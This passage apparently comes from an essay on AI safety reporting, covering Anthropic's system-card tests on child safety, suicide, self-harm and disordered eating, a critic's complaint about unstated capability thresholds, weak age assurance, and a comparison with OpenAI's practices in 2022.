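Anthropic now also reports on vulnerable users, and one of its recent cards has separate tests for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. The company publishes unflattering results too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, found that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking people and about influence operations. The two models had similar results on child safety and mental health.

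Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's decisions about dangerous capabilities remain "a function of vibes", because the company reports rising test scores without saying what score would have triggered stricter protections. He thinks most of the decisions have been good, but outsiders cannot check a release against an unstated threshold. Of all the safeguards, age assurance has progressed the least. In December 2025 Anthropic still asked Claude's users to confirm that they were adults, and relied on software to flag conversations in which users said they were minors.

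Part of the contrast with 2022 is because models can now do much more. GPT-3.5 was too weak to need Fable's filters against biological weapons, so OpenAI can't be blamed for lacking them. The tests for distressed users are a fairer comparison. Anthropic describes testing Claude, without the hidden instructions that normally guide it, on single messages about suicide and self-harm, some clearly dangerous, some harmless and some ambiguous. This test requires a list of messages and people qualified to judge the replies, and OpenAI could have arranged both before November 2022.
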